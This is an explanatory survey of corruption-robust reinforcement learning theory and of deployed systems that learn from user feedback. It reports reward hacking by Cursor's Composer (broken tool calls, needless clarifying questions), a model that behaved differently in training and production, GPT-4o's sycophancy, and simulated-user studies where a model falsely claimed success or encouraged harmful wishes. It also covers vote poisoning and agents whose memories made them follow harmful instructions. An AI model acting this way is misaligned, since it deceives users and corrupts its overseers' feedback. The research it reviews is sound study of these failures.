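Most algorithms with a regret guarantee explore by "optimism". They compute a confidence interval for the value of each action and choose the action with the highest upper limit. A common upper limit for an arm is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of pulls of that arm. An arm that the learner has rarely tried has a wide interval, so it gets another chance.

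If an attacker turns every reward from A into 0, A's average stays at 0, and the learner returns to A only while √(2 ln t / n) is above B's upper limit, which soon settles near 0.5. Over a million rounds, the learner pulls A about 110 times. About 77 of those pulls would have given a reward of 1, so the attacker alters only about 77 rewards. The learner loses nearly 200,000 in reward, compared with about 140 without the attack.

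The interval for arm A runs from −0.5 to 0.5, which excludes the true value of 0.7. It is narrow because the formula accounts for random noise but not for corrupted rewards. The learner then rarely pulls A, so the false average persists even if the attack has stopped.

If the learner knows C, the number of false rewards, it can widen its confidence intervals. With rewards between 0 and 1, C false rewards can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so adding C/n to the upper limit keeps the true value inside the interval. With the wider intervals, the learner keeps returning to A until the true rewards outweigh the false ones. It also tests B for longer, because C/n stays above the gap of 0.2 until it has pulled B 5C times. Each pull of B earns 0.2 less than a pull of A on average, so those 5C pulls lose a total reward of C.

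In practice, nobody knows how many false rewards to expect. The learner loses its protection if the guess is too low and wastes time on bad actions if it is too high.

### Parallel learners that see different amounts of corruption

Lykouris and colleagues avoid the guess by running about log₂ T learners side by side, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Learner ℓ is meant to withstand up to 2^ℓ corrupted episodes, and it adds each episode to its own data with a probability of about 2^−ℓ.

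If the adversary corrupts 100 episodes, learner 1 receives up to half of them, but learner 7 receives 100 / 128 ≈ 0.8 on average. Out of a million episodes, learner 7 still receives nearly 8,000. The adversary can't target learner 7 because it has to decide whether to corrupt an episode before a random draw assigns that episode to a learner.

Each learner calculates an upper and a lower limit for the value of every action, using two sets of data:

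- its own episodes, with a small extra allowance for the few corrupted ones that may have reached it;
- all episodes, with a large extra allowance proportional to 2^ℓ / n, the same kind of correction as C/n above.

It keeps the tighter limit. The highest-numbered learner, which is the most robust, then starts with all actions and removes any whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. It passes the remaining list to the next learner down, which removes more, and so on to learner 1. Each learner acts optimistically, but only within the list it has received. The learners make new lists for every episode.

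In the attack on arm A, learner 1 soon ranks B above A. Learner 7 receives almost none of the false rewards and eventually establishes that A is better. It then removes B from its list, which forces learner 1 to pull A as well. The correction is slow because learner 7 learns from only one episode in 128, and learner 1 keeps pulling B in the meantime. This delay is why C multiplies the √T term in the regret bound.

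In tasks with several steps, learner 1 may head for states that learner 7's policy never reaches, leaving learner 7 with no data to correct it there. Lykouris and colleagues therefore let control pass from one learner to a more robust one during an episode, with a small probability at each step and never in the other direction. The last learner in control receives the episode's data, so learner 7 gets some experience of the states that learner 1's actions lead to.

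They also show that eliminating actions is not enough without optimism, because a learner that chooses at random among the remaining actions may take exponentially long to reach a distant state. If only one sequence of 20 actions leads there and each step offers two choices, the learner reaches it about once in a million episodes.

### From a multiplied cost to an added one

The regret bound of Lykouris and colleagues is (1 + C)√T + C², ignoring factors that depend on the size of the task. Once C approaches √T, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. Two papers from 2021 gave bounds in which C no longer multiplies √T.

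*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) treats each complete policy as a bandit arm. Its algorithm never permanently discards a policy, but keeps testing each one with a frequency proportional to 1 / (estimated gap)², where the gap is how much worse the policy is than the best one. A policy that looks 0.1 worse than the best gets a quarter as many tests as one that looks 0.05 worse. A good policy can therefore recover from false rewards early on.

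The first algorithm's regret bound measures reward corruption and transition corruption separately, and the algorithm works without being given either amount. Against an adversary that acts before seeing the chosen policy, the regret is about √T plus (1 + transition corruption) × C, where C is the total corruption. If only rewards are corrupted, the added regret is proportional to C. A second algorithm handles an adversary that acts after seeing each action, with added regret of C². Neither algorithm is practical, because both have to evaluate a vast set of policies. A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies.

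Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, achieved a regret bound of √T + C with an efficient algorithm that doesn't need to know C. Like Lykouris and colleagues, they run several copies of a learner with different guesses about C, but they compare the copies' rewards instead of restricting their actions.

Over a million episodes, the lowest guess is about √T, or 1,000; going lower is unnecessary because the bound already contains √T. The copy with this guess runs at least half of the time, the copy with twice the guess a quarter of the time, the next an eighth, and so on. Each copy's guess therefore implies about the same amount of corruption in the episodes it runs. If the copy with the lowest guess earns 0.5 per episode while a more cautious copy earns 0.7, and neither chance nor the copies' permitted losses can explain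 the difference, the lowest guess must be too low. The algorithm then drops that copy and starts again with the next guess as the lowest.

This is faster than waiting for a learner that gets only one in every C episodes. As long as C is below the lowest guess, a copy with an adequate guess runs at least half the time.

The table compares the three bounds over a million episodes, where the agent can lose at most 1 per episode. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the task, so only the bounds' relative sizes are meaningful.

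| Work | Bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | Efficient to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | No guarantee | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, stronger adversary | √T + C² | 11,000 | No guarantee | No |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | Yes |

All three papers also give better bounds for tasks where one policy is clearly better than the rest. Wei and colleagues replace √T with 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero and the bound goes back to √T. Lykouris and colleagues use a finer measure based on gaps between actions. When Wei and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether any algorithm could combine that measure with an added term of only C.

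### Why no learner can avoid a loss proportional to C

A short argument with the two arms shows that the last bound must include C. Suppose that in one world, A gives a reward with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5, and that in a second world these probabilities are swapped. In both worlds, an adversary replaces every reward in the first C rounds with the result of a fair coin toss, whichever arm the learner pulls.

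During these rounds the learner's records contain nothing about which world it is in. It must therefore behave the same way in both, apart from its own random choices. Let n be the average number of times it pulls A in the C rounds. Then

regret in the first world = 0.2 × (C − n)

regret in the second world = 0.2 × n

The two losses add up to 0.2C, so at least one is 0.1C or more. With C = 1,000, every learner loses at least 100 in one of the worlds. Knowing C in advance, or knowing exactly which rounds are false, would not help.

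A broken sensor that returns random readings for 1,000 rounds would have the same effect as this adversary. For tasks with many steps, Lykouris and colleagues compare the learner with an ideal agent that knows what each episode will be like, and show that the unavoidable loss is proportional to C times the length of an episode. A skilful attack can do more damage than a broken sensor to a badly designed learner, but for the best learners the damage differs at most by factors that don't depend on T.

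### Larger state spaces and results from 2026

The bounds so far are for tabular tasks, where the agent keeps separate statistics for every state and action. To cover larger tasks, theorists assume that values follow a formula with d features, such as a weighted sum. One false reward can then affect every state, because it changes the weights that the agent uses in all of them. Wei and colleagues show that the standard optimistic algorithms can have a regret of √(CT) when carried over to linear tasks. For C = 100 and a million rounds, that is 10,000, compared with 1,100 for √T + C. They also achieve √T + C for linear tasks, but only with algorithms that are too slow to run.

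The number of features, d, can matter more than C. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives Wei and colleagues' full bound as d^4.5 √T + d⁴C for linear bandits whose options change from round to round. With 10 features, each unit of corruption could add 10,000 to the bound. An earlier improvement to d√T + d^1.5 C cut this to about 32, but it assumed that each round's options are independent of the last round's. The 2026 paper extends the improved bound to options that depend on the previous round's.

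For more general functions, *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) gave the first bound for full reinforcement learning in which the corruption term is added and not multiplied by T. Its algorithm gives less weight to records it is very uncertain about, since a false reward can shift the estimate most where the agent has little other data. The corruption term is C times the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of observations can be when a learner that knows only the class of functions cannot reliably predict each one from those before it. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers one-step tasks with general functions, but its tuning formula contains C, so the user has to supply a limit on C.

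Di and Gu (October 2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why algorithms that use importance weights are vulnerable to an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's action. If the learner picks an action 1% of the time, it divides that action's reward by 0.01 to make up for the rounds in which it picked something else. An attacker who waits for the learner to pick that action and then changes the reward by 1 shifts the estimated total by 100. For K actions with d features, Di and Gu's algorithm limits the regret to about √(dT log K) + dC. No algorithm can improve on the dC term by more than logarithmic factors, but this one requires C as an input.

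### When a fixed share of the data is false

The corruption budget C stays small compared with T only if the corruption eventually stops or becomes rarer. If a faulty logging system falsifies 1% of the records for as long as it runs, then C = 0.01T and the average loss per episode never falls to zero.

Suppose an attacker can set the rewards in a randomly chosen one sixth of all rounds, and sets arm A's to 0 and arm B's to 1. A then appears to give a reward with probability 5/6 × 0.7 = 0.583, and B with probability 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 = 0.583. If the arms' true probabilities were swapped, the opposite attack would produce the same apparent probabilities. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases, so every learner loses at least 0.1 per round on average in one of them, or 100,000 over a million rounds.

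With smaller shares, the agent can still learn approximately. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study Q-learning when each reward has a probability ε of being false, and a false reward can have any value. They replace the raw reward in each update with a trimmed average of all rewards recorded so far for that state and action. Half of the records set a lower and an upper cutoff, and the algorithm averages the other half after removing values outside them. A second check rejects averages that are implausibly large. The error in the learned values is then at most about

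1/√T + √ε

times factors for the task. The size of the false rewards doesn't matter, since the cutoffs remove huge ones. The algorithm needs an upper limit on ε.

The √ε term is unavoidable when true rewards can occasionally be very large. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) proves a similar limit using two environments that an attacker can make indistinguishable. In one version of the construction, with ε = 1%, the true reward in the first environment is usually 0 but is +10 about 0.25% of the time, and in the second it is −10 equally often. The attacker uses part of its 1% to add −10s in the first and +10s in the second, so the recorded rewards look the same although the true averages are +0.025 and −0.025. Reducing ε a hundredfold shrinks the resulting error only tenfold. If true rewards don't vary at all, as with a verifier that is right unless someone tampers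 with it, Maity and Mitra point out that the median recovers them exactly whenever fewer than half of the recorded rewards are false.

Their first method had a weak guarantee when some states were rarely visited, because its bound divided the corruption term by the frequency of the least visited state-action pair. If that pair occurred once in 1,000 steps, the corruption term grew a thousandfold. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removed this factor by collecting a large batch of records before each update. The new method also tolerates false records of the next state.

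Both results leave out the hardest part of the problem. The agent follows a fixed rule that keeps it visiting every state and action, so false rewards can't stop it from collecting the data it needs. The false records are also picked at random, and the attacker chooses only what to write in them. An attacker who could concentrate the false records on the rarest state would do more harm.

Schlisselberg and colleagues study corruption that always occurs in the same place, such as at one vulnerable router in a network. If that router is corrupted in every episode, the earlier bounds grow in proportion to T, even though everything else works normally. Their analysis instead assumes that the adversary controls the transitions at a few fixed steps of each episode, and it compares the learner with the best fixed policy in the altered environment. When those steps are consecutive, each additional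 one multiplies the regret bound by √(SA), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions (a factor of 6.3 with 10 states and 4 actions). The bound still grows only as √T, or as T^(2/3) if the vulnerable steps are unknown.

### Telling an attack from a real change

Resistance to corruption conflicts with the ability to follow change. Suppose a learner has established that A pays with probability 0.7 and B with 0.5. Then A's observed average falls to 0.3 for 1,000 rounds, while B's stays the same. There are two possible readings:

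- An attacker is turning 1s into 0s on 57% of A's successful pulls... and A still really pays 0.7. The learner should keep pulling A, and each pull of B costs 0.2.
- A really has got worse. The learner should switch to B, and each pull of A costs 0.2.

The records are the same in both cases, so the learner pulls A the same number of times on average. If that number is n, the learner loses 0.2 × (1,000 − n) in the first case and 0.2 × n in the second. The two losses add up to 200, so at least one of them must be 100 or more. A learner that ignores the fall loses 0 in the first case and 200 in the second, one that switches at once loses about 200 in the first and about 0 in the second, and one that divides its pulls equally loses 100 in either case.

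If A's average returns to 0.7 when the episode ends, the attacker may have stopped or the arm may have recovered. Finding out which happened requires information from outside the record, such as a second meter on the same arm or a log of who had access to the first meter.

### Algorithms for changing environments

Researchers who study changing environments usually measure dynamic regret, which compares the agent with a policy that may change whenever the environment does. According to Lykouris and colleagues, Wei and Luo (2021) achieved the best possible rate of √(LT) for an environment that switches L times. Such algorithms treat every shift in the data as a real change in the environment.

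They can also handle some corruption, because an isolated false episode counts as two switches, one away from the normal environment and one back. The guarantees differ greatly with the pattern of false or changed episodes. Here are both bounds for a million episodes, again without factors for the size of the task.

| Type of algorithm | Bound | 100 scattered false episodes | One lasting change halfway through |
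|---|---|---|---|
| Resists corruption | √T + C | 1,100 | 501,000 |
| Follows change | √(LT) | 14,000 | 1,000 |

If an algorithm is designed to resist corruption, its guarantee becomes useless after a lasting change, because every later episode counts as corrupted. An algorithm designed to follow change has a weaker guarantee against scattered errors because it must remain able to adapt to a new environment. For a single burst of 1,000 odd episodes, as in the example with arm A, both types have similar guarantees. The environment switches only twice, and an algorithm that follows the false rewards during the burst loses at most about C in reward.

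Di and Gu's setting includes both problems, since the true rewards can change in every round and the attacker also falsifies the records. But their regret compares the learner with the best single action for the whole run, so a learner that doesn't follow each change can have low regret and still take the 100-point loss in the example. The agent itself can also cause the change. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents whose environment responds to each policy they deploy, while a fixed share of the recorded rewards and next states is false.

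### How far the theorems are from deep networks

The tables omit large factors. For the tabular algorithm that Wei and colleagues build on, the corruption term is C multiplied by the number of states, the number of actions, and further factors for episode length. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a single corrupted episode could add 10,000 to the bound, even before the factors for episode length. Camera images have far more than 1,000 possible states, and an agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't count visits to a state.

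Some regret guarantees are too loose to be useful even on a tiny task. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) covers policy optimization, which is closer to the algorithms used with deep networks. With corruption C, its regret bound is about U + √(UC), where U is proportional to the square of the episode length, the fourth power of the number of states, the number of actions and log² T, divided by the smallest gap between actions. With 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a gap of 0.1, U is about 7.6 billion after a million episodes. An agent that can earn at most 1 per step could lose no more than 10 million in that time, so the bound rules nothing out, although the true regret may be far lower.

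The guarantees for general functions depend on quantities such as the eluder dimension instead of the number of states, and are useful only if these quantities are small. They also assume that the learner finds the best-fitting function in its class at each stage. Training a deep network by gradient steps does not ensure this, and a network that has lost plasticity may fail to fit the true data even after the false data stop.

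Experiments do little to close the gap. Maity and Mitra tested their batch method on a grid world with 100 states, where the attacker replaced some rewards with −1,000,000. Ordinary Q-learning failed even when only 0.1% of rewards were false, while the robust version stayed close to the correct values. But such extreme rewards are easy to filter out, and a careful attacker would choose believable ones.

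For language models, the assumption of a limited corruption budget is often the first to fail. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, C is about a tenth of all episodes, so a bound of √T + C permits an average loss of 0.1 per episode however long training lasts.

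## Deployed systems that learn from their users

A product that learns from its users receives imperfect feedback. People accept code they haven't read, reject good suggestions because they have changed their minds, and occasionally vote dishonestly. Companies have described several cases where this learning went wrong, but they usually changed many things at once, so their accounts rarely separate the causes. Experiments with simulated users or deliberately introduced errors separate the causes better, but they use smaller systems.

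The company that makes the code editor Cursor trains its own language models and gives one of the fuller accounts of learning from users. All the figures for its products are the company's own.

### Rewards from accepted and rejected code

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports more than 400 million requests a day and gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

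0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward if it shows only suggestions that users would accept more than 25% of the time. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

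Random mistakes by users would slow this kind of learning and also move the 25% threshold. Suppose users accept 10% of useless suggestions by reflex and reject 20% of useful ones. The chance of acceptance is then 0.1 + 0.7 × the chance that the suggestion is useful, so it reaches 25% when that chance is only 21%. If users accepted a quarter of useless suggestions, the model would lose nothing on average by showing something every time. These mistaken acceptances don't cancel out as they would in GRPO, because showing nothing always earns 0.

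### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor first trains it in simulated programming environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers. The simulated computers are also imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish real environments from simulated ones and behaves differently in training than in production. Training on real sessions avoids this distribution shift.

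In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor does this:

1. It collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for significant regressions, partly on its own benchmark.
5. It releases the new version to users.

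The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a later version of the model, describes the same practice.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. The company measures whether edits persist in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. An edit can persist because it is correct or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. Feedback usually arrives within an hour, so a bug that appears a week later comes too late to affect the next update.

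Frequent releases keep the data on-policy or close to it, which avoids biased updates. For Tab, Jain reports that releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues add that older data makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. For example, a version may write too few comments, so users respond better when it writes more. Data from that version will keep favouring comments even after the updated model writes too many.

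They also say that the reward is noisy, so training needs large batches to make progress. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, an improved Composer 1.5 made edits that persisted 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, the new rate is 81.8%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 7,300 edits from each version. A single five-hour update probably produces a much smaller improvement, and detecting a change a tenth as large would take about 100 times as many edits.

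Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Even if the differences are real, the test compares whole versions and can't show what caused them. Faster responses alone might have made users less dissatisfied. Both quality measures are also close to what Composer trains on, so they could improve even if it had only learned to write edits that look right.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

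Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A behaviour can become more common in this way without earning a reward. Suppose Composer fails at one kind of task 70% of the time, and training uses a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so updates make genuine attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

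In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, especially when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't penalize asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. It then changed the reward function to stabilize the rate, though it hasn't said how.

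The Tab reward helps explain the mistake. Zero is a fair reward for showing no suggestion, because the programmer carries on typing, but a user who asks for an edit and gets a needless question loses time. If that loss is worth −0.2 but the model receives 0, the model will ask a question whenever the expected reward for an edit is below 0. At −0.1, for example, the user would still prefer the edit.

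Both failures are cases of reward hacking, because they are systematic errors that the policy learned to exploit. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, who complain when their code doesn't work. But complaints help only if they affect the reward, and when Cursor discarded the broken calls, it also discarded users' reactions to them.

Comparing each new version with the previous one may not reveal such a drift. If the editing rate fell by 1% with each release, no single comparison would look alarming, but at almost five releases a day the rate would halve in about two weeks. A developer would notice the decline sooner by also comparing each version with a fixed earlier one.

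### User ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

Users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

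A small change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall (0.16 − 0.10). With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it scores 0.01 higher (0.15 − 0.14), and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the new version because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' ratings, so both would favour flattery if users preferred it. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused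 too much on short-term feedback.

As with Composer, the error was systematic. It's unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI's accounts include no comparison with a version trained without them. OpenAI describes occasional large updates, so its loop was much slower than Cursor's.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested user ratings on their own a year earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error message. Users gave bad ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

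In another task, users told the model about harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, as if they were talking to a therapist. Even when only 2% of users gave good ratings for encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. It could treat the two groups differently because the conversations contained clues about each user's character. If the model had been unable to tell users apart, encouragement might have earned +1 from 2% of them and −1 from 98%, an average of −0.96, and training would have removed it.

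The result resembles a backdoor, though nobody planted it. This model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, because the tests didn't contain the clues that trigger the behavior.

Williams and colleagues found no reliable fix. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

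Language models simulated all the users, and the researchers decided what the vulnerable ones would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist. It does not measure how many there are or how strongly their ratings would affect a commercial product with other reward signals.

### Whether a few votes can change a model for everyone

Dishonest users can try to mislead the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote on answers but can't edit the answers or the training data. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to state a falsehood, then votes for the answers that contain it. Hillel and colleagues simulated this attacker's feedback, mixed it with ordinary feedback, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

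| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's examples | Ordinary examples | Type of question | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | Two choices | 51–65% (5% before) |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | Two choices | 81% (34% before) |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | Two choices | 73% (34% before) |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | Open | 60% |
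| Invented facts | 5,000 | 5,000 | Open | 16% |

The number of dishonest examples mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them. A company with millions of users therefore can't assume that honest votes will cancel out a few hundred dishonest ones. The model's general ability hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the attack.

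The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 200 false examples, it still described the invented animal as unknown when asked an open question. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it more common. The main results also depend on the training method, KTO, which trains on single votes. With DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the model gave the attacker's answer only 11% of the time on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the effects comparable.

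The researchers did not attack a commercial product. A company could limit how many votes from one account enter training, which would force an attacker to control more accounts.

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay may be an earlier case of users deliberately misleading a deployed learner. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. In its apology, preserved by the AI Incident Database, the company said that it had filtered and stress-tested Tay, and that a coordinated attack exploited a vulnerability within 24 hours. Tay posted racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

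IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), users reportedly got some of the offensive messages by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, while others were Tay's own responses. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated.

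Tay's messages that only repeated a phrase don't show that anybody poisoned its training, because a chatbot can repeat a phrase without learning from it. Its other messages might have come from what it learned during its first 24 hours online, or from text it had learned before its release. Microsoft's account supports calling the incident an attack, but it doesn't establish that Tay used reinforcement learning or that the attack changed what Tay had learned.

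### Agents that write skills from flawed records

Some agents learn after release without changing their weights. They write down lessons or procedures from completed tasks and reread them before similar ones. This is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because no update adjusts the network to raise a reward, but an error in the agent's record can still affect later tasks. Researchers can add one kind of error to the record at a time, which is hard to do in a live product.

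In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for writing such skills, each with two language models. The tasks included editing spreadsheets, finding answers in documents and acting in a simulated household. After the learning phase, they froze the skills and tested the agents on new tasks without added noise. The table shows results averaged over the six combinations of method and model.

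| Noise during learning | Average score on clean tasks | Share of the learning gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 66.3% | – |
| None | 71.1% | 100% |
| Irrelevant or distracting text in instructions | 68.3% | 42% |
| Results matched with the wrong attempt | 68.0% | 36% |
| About a quarter of the recorded text missing | 68.0% | 34% |
| Irrelevant or similar-looking evidence | 67.5% | 25% |

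Without the noise, the agents would have gained under five points, and the noise removed about three of those. In one case, a flawed skill made an agent misread rows that were already filled in and overwrite a spreadsheet's total.

Matching results to the wrong attempts did as much damage as missing text, even though all the results and records were genuine. Yu and colleagues measured the share of mismatched inputs in two cases and found only 15% and 21%. A product that receives users' reactions an hour after an edit could make the same mistake by attaching a reaction to the wrong edit.

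Yu and colleagues tested one method on spreadsheet tasks and found that learning from instructions with distracting text didn't prepare the agent to handle such text. When the test instructions contained distracting text, an agent that had learned from similar instructions scored 71.3%, compared with 77.5% for one that had learned from clean instructions. This agrees with the cart-pole experiments. But an agent with no learned skills scored 83.8%, so even learning from clean instructions had made the agent easier to distract.

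### Safety lost through harmless experience

Accurate records of harmless tasks can also cause problems. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful instructions. The table shows how often the agents carried out these instructions in a web browser. For the last column, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length to check whether a longer prompt alone had an effect.

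| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Some of these differences are small, but the pattern is consistent. When Zhao and colleagues built memories another way, the rate rose for all seven models they tried, on all three sets of safety tests. They attribute the rise mainly to the content of the memories, which showed how to carry out tasks but included no examples of when to refuse.

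Part of the rise in unsafe behaviour reflects greater competence. In simulated household tasks, 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe behaviour happened mainly because the memories helped the agent produce output in the right format. In those cases, the agent had previously failed to carry out the instruction rather than refused it.

The threat here is distribution shift, because the agents had adapted to harmless tasks and were then given harmful ones. The records were all accurate and nobody had tampered with anything, so checking each memory for errors would not have helped. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, the agents carried out fewer harmful instructions, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often.

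## The European Union's robustness rule for systems that keep learning

Cursor and OpenAI decided for themselves how to test what their systems had learned from users. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, will soon require companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them robust. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some broad ethical principles into binding requirements for such systems. Article 15 covers noise, distribution shift and attack, but sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

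### Which systems the rule covers, and when

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act or because it is part of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The Annex III uses include biometrics and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) mentions, judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, so a language model trained with a faulty checker comes under Article 15 only as part of a high-risk system.

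In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's timeline gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also changed which products the rule covers. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, according to the amended text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

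A bigger change for robots is that the EU moved its machinery regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 15 isn't one of them. A factory robot that keeps learning may therefore not be directly subject to Article 15, and its robustness rules would have to come from machinery law. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission may limit Article 15 where product law already protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

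### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It also sets more specific duties, which correspond roughly to the three threats.

| Duty | Closest threat | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Noise, and changes in the environment | The error rate or size of change to withstand |
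| Control of feedback loops after release | Shift caused by the system's own learning | How far behaviour may move, and from which version |
| Resilience to data and model poisoning | Attack | The corruption budget, and what the attacker knows |

The rule on errors requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to problems in the system or its environment. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. These measures suit a system that has finished learning better than one that is still learning. A spare sensor can replace a broken one, but it can't undo what a policy has already learned from the faulty readings.

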